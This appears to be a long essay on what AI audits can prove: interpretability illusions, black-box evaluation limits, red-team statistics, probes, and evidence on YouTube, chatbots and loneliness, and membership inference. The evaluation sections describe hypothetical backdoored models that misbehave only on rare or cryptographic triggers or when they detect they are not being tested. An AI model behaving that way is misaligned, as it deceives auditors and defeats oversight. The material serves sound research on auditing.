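Suppose an auditor now patches only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Here v·a = √2 and v·b = 0, so the patched state is (1, 1) and the output rises to 1. The auditor might conclude that the network uses the diagonal to tell A from B, although the output is the same for both. The diagonal combines two numbers in the state. One differs between A and B but doesn't affect the output, while the other affects the output but is the same for A and B.

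Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model tasked with identifying which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. The direction seemed to encode the order of the names, but it was in a layer that contributed very little to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere that did carry this information and confirmed its role with further experiments. The same illusion can affect attempts to edit facts. A researcher may change a model's output about the Eiffel Tower by editing weights that never stored the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores it.

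Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole state helps expose this kind of error. In the example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives the state (1, −1) and an output of −1. The effects of the two diagonals, +1 and −1, add up to the whole-state effect of 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the whole-state effect when the changes are small. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction.

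Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this is common in published results. In one study, patching a single direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole state scores 100%. They trace most of the excess to the usual algorithm for finding such directions, which maximises the direction's effect and so tends to select directions that overshoot. When they changed the algorithm to match the network's own effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. An auditor who reports the effect of a learned direction should also report the whole-state effect. Even if the two agree, the network may not be using that direction, because other directions may have the same effect.

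### States the model never reaches

In the example, the illusory patch put the layer into the state (1, 1), which neither input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the states that occur naturally fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The paper reports similar shifts with three popular methods in real models.

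An unnatural state is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference. But it can activate parts of the network that are otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, and moved inputs from one class to the other by adding the average difference between the classes. For one input, the answer changed only because of a unit that stays at zero for every natural input in either class. The network never reaches its answer that way on its own, so the experiment only appeared to confirm how it tells the classes apart. They also show that a patch can seem harmless in one context and cause a different error in another.

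As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose penalising patches that produce unusual states while an algorithm searches for the right direction. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the method less accurate. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces the risk of activating hidden routes but can't eliminate it.

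Some auditors create unnatural states on purpose. Casper and colleagues recommend attacking a model's internal state to test its worst-case behaviour, because some failures are easier to find this way than by searching for inputs that cause them. It is reassuring if a model stays safe even when auditors push its activations towards harmful behaviour. If the model fails, the auditors still need to find out whether any input could cause the same failure.

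### Matching a network to a simpler program

Causal abstraction tests whether a whole network works like a simpler program, whereas patching tests one part at a time. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applies causal abstraction to sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The simpler program has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other person's name.

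To run the test, the researcher first chooses a map, which is a rule for translating between the network's activations and the program's variable. They then change the variable so that the giver counts as the first person named, and the program now answers Kristi. Next they use the map to make the corresponding change in the network, with activations taken from a sentence where the first person is the giver, and check whether the network also answers Kristi. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network and the program agree.

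Researchers usually learn the map from data, and Sutter and colleagues prove that this can make the test meaningless. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any program that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that for every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it. A sufficiently complicated map can then, in effect, compute the program's answer itself and select a state that produces it.

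The proof doesn't establish that researchers can learn such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues did so in their experiments. They reached 100% accuracy on new sentences with language models that had random weights. They also matched the program to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

One solution is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match. A match with a restricted map is therefore evidence that the network has learned something like the program. However, there is good evidence that models sometimes store information nonlinearly, so an auditor who finds no match with a linear map may have missed a mechanism that the network contains. This is a serious weakness when the auditor wants to show that a dangerous mechanism is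 absent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If an auditor's method also finds a "deception feature" in the random copy, finding one in the trained model means little. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

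### Several explanations for one network

A network can pass all these checks and still have more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program could compute this in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

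The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the computation alone. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. Working in the other direction, they started with two candidate programs and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network, including at least one for each program.

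Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other small networks. The number of explanations rose steeply with network size but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. They acknowledge that large language models may be different, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem goes away.

This weakens the argument that a mechanism generalises better than a list of outputs. Two explanations can fit every test result and still imply different repairs. If one circuit is enough to produce a harmful behaviour, removing another may leave the behaviour in place. More varied interventions can rule out some explanations, and an auditor should disclose when several remain.

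### Stating the assumptions

Economists who use an instrumental variable usually have to state and defend the exclusion restriction. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the same practice in ten papers on model internals. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed them in part. Eight relied at least partly on a measure of how well the explanation fitted the model, without separating fit from whether the explanation identified the cause.

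The ten papers were chosen to cover different methods and publication venues, so they don't show how common the omission is. Only one person coded them. In a second sample of 30 papers, two coders again found no section on assumptions, but they worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely reveal one. They also disagreed on 43% of the papers when judging how fully each disclosed its assumptions.

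The recommendation doesn't depend on those counts. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the patched components include every route to the behaviour, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. The network with two refusal components violates the first assumption, and the diagonal patch violates the second. If auditors state their assumptions, readers can see which further experiments to ask for, though the assumptions may still be false.

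Other researchers respond by claiming less. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues use the kind of learned direction that Makelov and colleagues criticised. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that their explanations still predict and control what a model does. This is a reasonable defence if control is the goal. If a steering vector halves the rate of harmful answers, a developer can use it without knowing whether the model has a direction for harm, provided they test it on the kinds of prompt users send. An auditor can't rely on the same defence when they have to say why the model gave a harmful answer, or that it contains no hidden objective.

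## The case that querying a model cannot certify safety

Auditors who study a model's internals struggle to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Auditors who only send queries have the same difficulty, because they can't try every input. Sceptics about safety testing have calculated how wrong an auditor can still be about a model that has answered every test prompt harmlessly.

Two papers from 2026 give the arithmetic. Both are single-author preprints, so some caution is warranted, but readers can check the main steps by hand.

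### A trigger that tests rarely meet

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves safely unless a prompt contains a trigger. The trigger appears in a share ε of test prompts and a larger share δ of user prompts. It can be an ordinary feature of the input rather than a secret password. Few test prompts may contain toxic language, although some users routinely write that way. A self-driving car may rarely meet snow in testing but drive through it regularly for an owner in the mountains. The trigger could also be any sign that the model is not being tested.

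Suppose an auditor sends m prompts drawn at random from the test set and then estimates the model's average loss in use, where loss is a score for harm between 0 and 1. Let L be the difference in average loss between prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The proof compares a model that is safe on every prompt with one that gives the same answers when the trigger is absent but harmful answers when it is present. If an auditor sends both models the same m prompts, the probability that none contains the trigger is at least (1 − ε)^m. In that case, the models give identical answers, so the auditor must give both the same loss estimate. But their true losses differ by at least δL, so the estimate's errors for the two models add up to at least δL.

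Averaged over the prompts the auditor might draw, the two errors therefore add up to at least δL(1 − ε)^m, so the larger average is at least half of that. This bound is twice Srivastava's because the published proof is less direct and loses a factor of two.

For example, if the trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000 and one real prompt in 10, then ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1. If a harmful answer counts as a loss of 1 and any other answer as 0, then L = 1. With 1,000 test prompts, there is a 90.5% chance that none contains the trigger, and the published bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. One model never gives a harmful answer and the other gives one to a tenth of its users' prompts, but both will probably give none during the test. An auditor who reports a rate of 5%, midway between the two true rates, will be wrong by 5 percentage points in either case.

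| Test prompts | Chance of meeting no trigger | Expected error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0.9 points |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 0.1 points |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 0.02 points |

For a 95% chance of meeting at least one trigger, the auditor needs about ln(20)/ε prompts, or about 30,000. The auditor also has to recognise the harmful answer. If an automatic scorer misses a fifth of harmful answers, the auditor needs about 37,000 prompts.

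If the test set contains no triggers, ε is 0 and sending more prompts never reduces the error. This is a failure of overlap, like the router that sent no sensitive chats to one version of a chatbot.

### What the theorem does not cover

The bound describes a worst case. Srivastava made the unsafe model as hard as possible to distinguish from the safe one, and acknowledges that the result doesn't show that ordinary trained models behave like this. A real model might also behave unsafely on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, which would make it easier to detect.

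The bound also assumes that the auditor draws prompts at random, whereas a good auditor follows up on suspicious answers. For auditors who choose each prompt in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound:

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

In the example, this is about 0.00002, a thousandth of the bound for random prompts. To defeat a clever search, Srivastava chooses the triggers at random from all possible prompts, so every new prompt has the same chance ε of being a trigger, whatever strategy the auditor uses. But this is also true of users' prompts. On average, only one in 10,000 of them will be a trigger, so the auditor can be wrong by much less. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a skilled search would miss a trigger that users meet one time in ten.

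Srivastava restores the large gap with a cryptographic construction. Each input contains two strings, and the model misbehaves only if they match according to a secret function. Someone with the key to that function adds matching strings to every input during deployment, while an auditor without the key has almost no chance of producing a match. The construction relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the auditor can compute the function. It is a reasonable model of sabotage, but conditions such as snow or toxic language are not secret, so an auditor who thinks of them can test for them.

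The auditor in these theorems also has no prompts from real use. If the operator supplied a random sample of them, each would have a one in ten chance of containing the trigger, so 29 would give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This supports the auditors who want records from systems in use. Before an operator releases a new version of a chatbot, an auditor could test it on prompts that users sent to the old version, though this would miss a trigger that isn't in the text of the prompt.

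### How much a clean result proves

Rare harms are hard to rule out even when test prompts resemble real ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures the value of a clean result with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result at the higher of two harm rates divided by its probability at the lower one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate.

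AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model answers all of them harmlessly, and the auditor wants to know whether its harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is

(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.594/0.771 = 0.77

An auditor who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. A developer who had halved the harm rate would therefore have little evidence of the improvement from this test.

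The same 520 answers are much more informative about common harms. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. The last column of the table compares each harm rate with half that rate.

| Harm rate | Chance that 520 answers are all harmless | Prompts needed to make a clean result less than 5% likely | Prompts needed for a clean result to cut the odds tenfold |
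|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

How much evidence to demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then ask for a ratio of 0.01 or less. At a harm rate of 1%, this takes 915 clean answers, which a developer can easily collect, but at 0.01% it takes about 92,000.

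Kaur uses these numbers against both critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless and developers who claim too much for them. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 clean answers are stronger evidence than a single harmful one. One harmful answer in 520 would favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five. At rates below about 0.13%, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than 520 clean ones.

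These calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers to prompts from the same template, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur regards this correction as approximate and does not claim that the rest of the mathematics is new, since statisticians published the underlying rule for zero events in 1983.

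An auditor also can't infer anything about real use from a clean result without assuming some link between test prompts and real ones. Kaur found that prompts within two popular benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real queries to chatbots. But most of those queries were ordinary, so the benchmarks might still be a good match for the real attacks they are meant to imitate.

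### Searches that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Testers who search skilfully for failures can learn far more from each attempt. Let q₁ be the probability that a search finds harmful behaviour in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so in an acceptably safe one. If n independent searches all fail, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))^n

In Kaur's invented example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. One failed search gives a ratio of 0.11, two give 0.012 and three give 0.0014. A benchmark that had to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean answers to match one failed search.

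A search's high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make its failure strong evidence of safety. If the search succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failures in a row would give a likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure of the better search. Developers who report only the success rate against unsafe models therefore leave out the rate against safe ones, which readers also need.

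Each search also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one search. A second search requires someone to start again without knowing what the first one found.

To estimate q₁, the auditor needs models that are known to be unsafe, and could use the models with planted behaviours in *AuditBench*. The best tool there succeeded 58% of the time, so one failed search would give a ratio of 0.42 at best. Three failed searches would lower this to 0.42³, or 0.07, only if their results were independent. If the tool instead always finds some kinds of behaviour and never finds others, repeating the search adds little.

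A sceptic can make the same objection to any small number of trials. A search that finds 90% of known flaws may have almost no chance of finding a trigger that nobody has thought of. The estimate of q₁ will also be too high if the audited model detects that it is being tested and the reference models did not.

### Rates, worst cases and the burden of proof

To state what black-box evidence supports, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor begins with a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The choice of presumption determines who has to produce the evidence.

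Suppose a rule allows a chatbot to answer at most 1% of a specified kind of prompt harmfully. If the auditor presumes that the chatbot complies, ten harmless answers leave that presumption in place, even though a chatbot that answers 2% of these prompts harmfully would pass this test 82% of the time. The developer then has no reason to supply more data. If the auditor instead presumes that the chatbot breaks the rule, the developer has to provide the evidence, and 299 harmless answers in a row are enough to reject that presumption at the usual 5% significance level.

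New York's rules for auditing hiring tools require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify whether the auditor should presume that a tool is fair or unfair. Cen and Alur point out that a test can reject a presumption but can't confirm one. An auditor who presumes that a tool is fair could therefore collect data indefinitely without getting a significant result showing that it is.

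The auditor must also state where the inputs come from. Black-box queries can be enough to check whether a rate stays within a limit for prompts from a named source. The trigger argument doesn't contradict this, because it concerns prompts from a different source. A rule might instead require that no prompt in a large set produces a harmful answer. Cen and Alur's framework allows for such a rule, but random sampling can't show that a model satisfies it, because the auditor may never send the one prompt that causes harm.

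Repeated testing weakens even a claim about rates. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer who can run the test 14 times on fresh prompts and publish the best result has about an even chance of reporting a pass.

### Does deeper access help?

Srivastava argues that auditors can get around the limits by looking inside the model with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations. Here the probe guesses whether the trigger is active. Its quality γ is the share of triggers that it detects plus the share of other prompts that it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate the average loss to within r, with a probability η of a larger error, the theorem says it is enough to have

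18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

prompts from real use, and the same number from the test set. Suppose a probe detects 90% of triggers and clears 95% of other prompts, so that γ is 0.85. For an estimate within 5 points, with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 55,000 prompts from each source.

This is a poor argument for white-box access. An auditor with prompts from real use could get the same precision without the probe by scoring the model's answers to about 740 prompts and taking the average. The advantage over the black-box auditor comes from the real prompts. The proof's correction for the probe's errors is also wrong. If triggers appeared in 10% of prompts and always led to harm, and nothing else did, the correction would put the harm rate on trigger prompts at 74% instead of 100%.

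Goyal and colleagues tested experimentally whether deeper access to a model improves audits. They trained probes on three audit tasks and varied each probe's size, its number of queries and how much of the model it could access. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average scores from a small classifier, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

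The second task was detecting manipulated responses, and success depended on internal access. The researchers measured success as the probability that the probe ranks a manipulated response above an honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data they had.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same kind of measure, access to one hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 scored by probes given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. An auditor trying to catch lies would therefore gain a lot from a small amount of internal access and little from further access.

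None of these tasks involved searching for a rare trigger, so the results don't show whether internal access would help to find one. They suggest that white-box auditors have a similar problem. Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other types, and for some types of lie, more access made the results worse.

### Declaring the assumptions

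No test can check all of its own assumptions, so *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend each assumption, and that outside experts review the defence. For tests of dangerous capabilities in an existing model, the main assumptions are that evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and that evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

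A test can underestimate what a model is able to do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart describe a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but can't show that it has no more.

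Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse by people. To assess that risk, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at getting harmful help from the model, and developers can give them an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training. That advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator found.

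Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, development of high-risk systems would stop unless reviewers judged that the assumptions very probably hold. They think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so the rule, applied strictly, could halt much of the work on the most capable models even if no test had found anything wrong. Readers will disagree about whether that is a reason to reject the rule.

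*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible standard. Assessors would still ask which assumptions rule out other explanations of a result, but the evidence they required would depend on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and what the alternatives are. A shop with a chatbot that writes product descriptions could reasonably assume that its test prompts cover what users will ask, because it could check the early answers and switch the chatbot off if the assumption was wrong. A developer whose model might help build a biological weapon would need much stronger evidence for the same assumption, because one failure could be impossible to undo.

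## Do observation and experiment agree on the same system?

Researchers have studied a few systems using both records and experiments. When the results seem to conflict, one may be wrong, or the two methods may have been used to answer different questions. Which explanation is right matters for research on YouTube's recommendations, the effect of chatbots on loneliness, and the detection of training data.

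### YouTube's recommendations

YouTube suggests videos on its homepage and in a sidebar, and its autoplay feature starts a new video when one ends. Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme politics.

Many researchers have studied YouTube's recommendations with scripted accounts, programs that choose videos by a fixed rule and record what YouTube recommends. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes one such audit during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Over twelve weeks, three computers ran 180 sessions a day. In each session, the program picked a news video at random, let autoplay choose the next four, and collected about 20 sidebar recommendations at several of the steps.

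Scripted audits have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one with 100,000 accounts, which found that YouTube tended to recommend videos from the account's own political side, especially to right-leaning accounts. Another, with 360 accounts, found that YouTube steered them away from the extremes. Both audits were experiments, so this factual conflict is not one between observation and experiment. The accounts in the two audits had different viewing histories, and YouTube may also have changed between the audits.

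Other studies use panels of real people who let a company record their browsing. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) summarise the findings in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. On average, people did not watch more radical videos over the months or within a session, and those who watched such videos also tended to visit similar websites. This suggests that people's own preferences matter more than the recommendations.

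Both sets of findings could be correct. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) simulated a system that recommends what similar users have watched. Simulated users who followed its recommendations blindly ended up with niche content, and extreme videos are usually niche. Users with preferences rarely chose those videos, and the system could respond by recommending them less. An audit with a scripted account that accepts every suggestion therefore measures what YouTube offers to someone with no preferences.

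*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) provides notation that separates two causal questions. Let A be the recommendations a user gets and O the user's reactions to them. An auditor who controls an account's clicks can estimate P(A | do(O)), the effect of behaviour on later recommendations. The worry about radicalisation also depends on P(O | do(A)), the effect of recommendations on people. An auditor who has only panel data on the videos people watched can't identify either effect without further assumptions.

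### Subtracting the user's choices

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to combine observation and experiment. They had the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, and took sequences of 120 YouTube videos from people who had watched at least 140. Only about 1% of the sequences belonged to the group dominated by far-right videos, so the researchers oversampled it. Their main experiment used 125 sequences, 93 from that group and 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news.

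For each sequence, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the same first 60 videos. One bot, the control, then watched the remaining 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules: always take the top video in the sidebar, pick one of the top 30 sidebar videos at random, or pick one of the top 15 homepage videos at random. The researchers scored each video from left to right by its channel and calculated

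preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive difference means the person watched more right-wing content than someone with the same history who followed YouTube's suggestions. For centrist users, the bots differed little. For far-right users, all three rules led to less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. In the published estimates, 30 extra far-right videos among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.06 to 0.09, or roughly one standard deviation of the scores. A separate experiment with people who watched mostly far-left videos gave similar results.

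The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube reacts when someone's viewing changes. Bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist person's videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

This is good evidence that blindly following YouTube's suggestions would have led these heavy viewers to more moderate videos. It does not show what they would have watched without any recommendations, because the control bot's videos came from people who were using the real YouTube. Suppose a woman would have watched 10 far-right videos out of 60 on a site with no recommendations. On YouTube, she picks the far-right videos out of long lists of suggestions and watches 20. A bot that always takes the top suggestion watches 12. Subtracting 12 from 20 gives 8, which looks like moderation by YouTube, but the recommendations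 have doubled her far-right viewing. This method would also count the recommendations' earlier influence on her tastes as her own preference.

The method assumes that a bot looks to YouTube like the person it copies. But the bots watched videos at about twice the normal pace, and a person's account may carry information that the bots lacked, such as searches and comments. If YouTube responded by giving the bots blander recommendations, the subtraction would not remove the error, because the control bot followed a script and only the other three bots used their recommendations. For the 17 heaviest viewers, subscribing the bots to each viewer's three most-visited channels changed the results little, which is some reassurance. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the years after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm, because nobody outside the company can rerun the old version.

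Later experiments tested the effect on human viewers. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and altered its recommendations to create the filter bubbles that critics fear. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the altered recommendations had only limited effects on polarization. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

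An experiment this short can't rule out an effect that builds up over years. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) warned in an earlier draft, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, that there are practical limits to the size of effect academic experiments can detect. Platforms can run longer experiments on their own users, as Facebook did with its feed around the 2020 US election.

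Most of the YouTube dispute is therefore about which question to answer. Scripted audits are the relevant evidence for a regulator concerned about what YouTube shows to new accounts. Recent evidence gives little support to the claim that YouTube turns moderate people into extremists, but nobody has yet randomised real users' recommendations for long enough to settle it.

### Chatbots and loneliness

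In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ChatGPT using both usage records and a randomised trial. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as pet names or requests for support. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature for three months.

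*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, 981 of whom completed it. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three instructions (personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic).

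In both the platform data and the trial, a small number of people accounted for much of the emotional use. On the platform, most heavy voice users almost never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered some of them in over half of their conversations.

The platform data and the trial results conflict on whether voice or text conversations are more emotional. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations from the platform, most signs of emotional use appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, ChatGPT's messages showed more emotional signs in text than in either voice mode. Fang and colleagues found that participants' own messages were also more emotional in text overall.

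Self-selection probably explains much of this. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet is likely to type, whereas someone who wants company may prefer to talk. The trial and the platform data aren't exactly comparable, because the trial gave most participants a topic and changed the personality of the voices. Still, an auditor who had only the platform data might have blamed the voice feature for a difference that already existed between the people who chose to talk and those who chose to type.

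### Who chooses to use a chatbot heavily

In both the platform data and the trial, heavy use was associated with more emotional dependence. The trial randomly assigned modes and topics but let participants decide how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. The link between time and dependence is therefore observational in both, so the trial does not experimentally confirm the platform finding.

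The trial did provide better controls. Fang and colleagues could adjust for age, sex and initial loneliness, and participants who used the chatbot more still ended up lonelier and spent less time with others. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and been lonelier at the end, even if the chatbot did no harm. The researchers also took the starting measurement of dependence only after a week of use.

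Random assignment affected how long people talked, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. Using the assigned mode as an instrument for time would still violate the exclusion restriction, since hearing a voice could affect loneliness apart from changing how long people talk.

The first version of the paper also compared the modes after adjusting for usage time, and reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent. Usage time is a possible mediator, so adjusting for it may distort the estimated effect of mode. In a revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of mode or topic, and consistently worse outcomes for people who chose to use the chatbot more.

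More than 60% of those recruited did not complete the trial, which could bias even the randomised comparisons if different kinds of people dropped out of different groups. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the change.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked randomly chosen French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a comparison group carried on as usual. Those who were asked became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants, half in each group.

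This doesn't contradict the earlier trial, which found no significant effects when it compared different ways of using a chatbot. The earlier trial was also much smaller, with groups of roughly 330 people compared with about 6,200 in the French study. If people's answers vary equally in both, the French study's estimates are more than four times as precise.

The French control group had no daily task, however, so part of the effect may have come from dwelling on personal matters every day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial that controlled for this. For two weeks, 296 new university students texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

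De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found in an experiment that companion apps relieve loneliness, and users' reviews suggested the same. The result may depend on when loneliness is measured. A conversation could make someone feel better for an hour but lonelier after a month if it replaces dinner with a friend.

Newer observational work suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* that lonely people seemed to turn to chatbots for company, and that this use may have made them lonelier over time. If so, comparing heavy users with light users overstates the harm, because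 some of the heavy users were already lonely. The French trial is better evidence that regular personal conversations can do harm, but it can't show how much harm several hours a day would do to someone who chose to talk that much.

### Did the developer train on this text?

Authors and publishers often want to know whether a developer trained a model on their work. Researchers call the attempt to find out membership inference. The usual method measures how predictable the model finds the text. For a text of n word fragments w₁ to wₙ, the model's loss is

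loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | the fragments before it)

Training on a text tends to lower its loss, so a low loss might indicate that the text was in the training data. An auditor has to know what the loss would have been without training on that text. Many researchers therefore compared texts from before the model's training cut-off, which were probably in the training data, with later texts, which couldn't have been.

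Publication date confounds this comparison. A news article from 2026 mentions people and events that are absent from the training data of a model trained in 2024. An article from 2023 is easier to predict even if the developer left it out of training, because hundreds of other articles covered the same events. The difference in loss between old and new articles therefore combines the effect of membership in the training data with the effect of age.

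In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr took eight published datasets used to evaluate membership tests and tried to tell texts in the training data from texts outside it without querying any model. Simple methods, such as looking for dates in the text, did better than the best tests that used the model. A high score on these datasets was therefore not evidence that a test could detect training data.

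Choosing old and new texts on similar subjects would help, but the auditor still couldn't say how often the test would wrongly indicate that a developer had trained on a text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Measuring this false-positive rate directly would require training the same model again without the text, which is far too expensive for a large model and impossible for an outsider.

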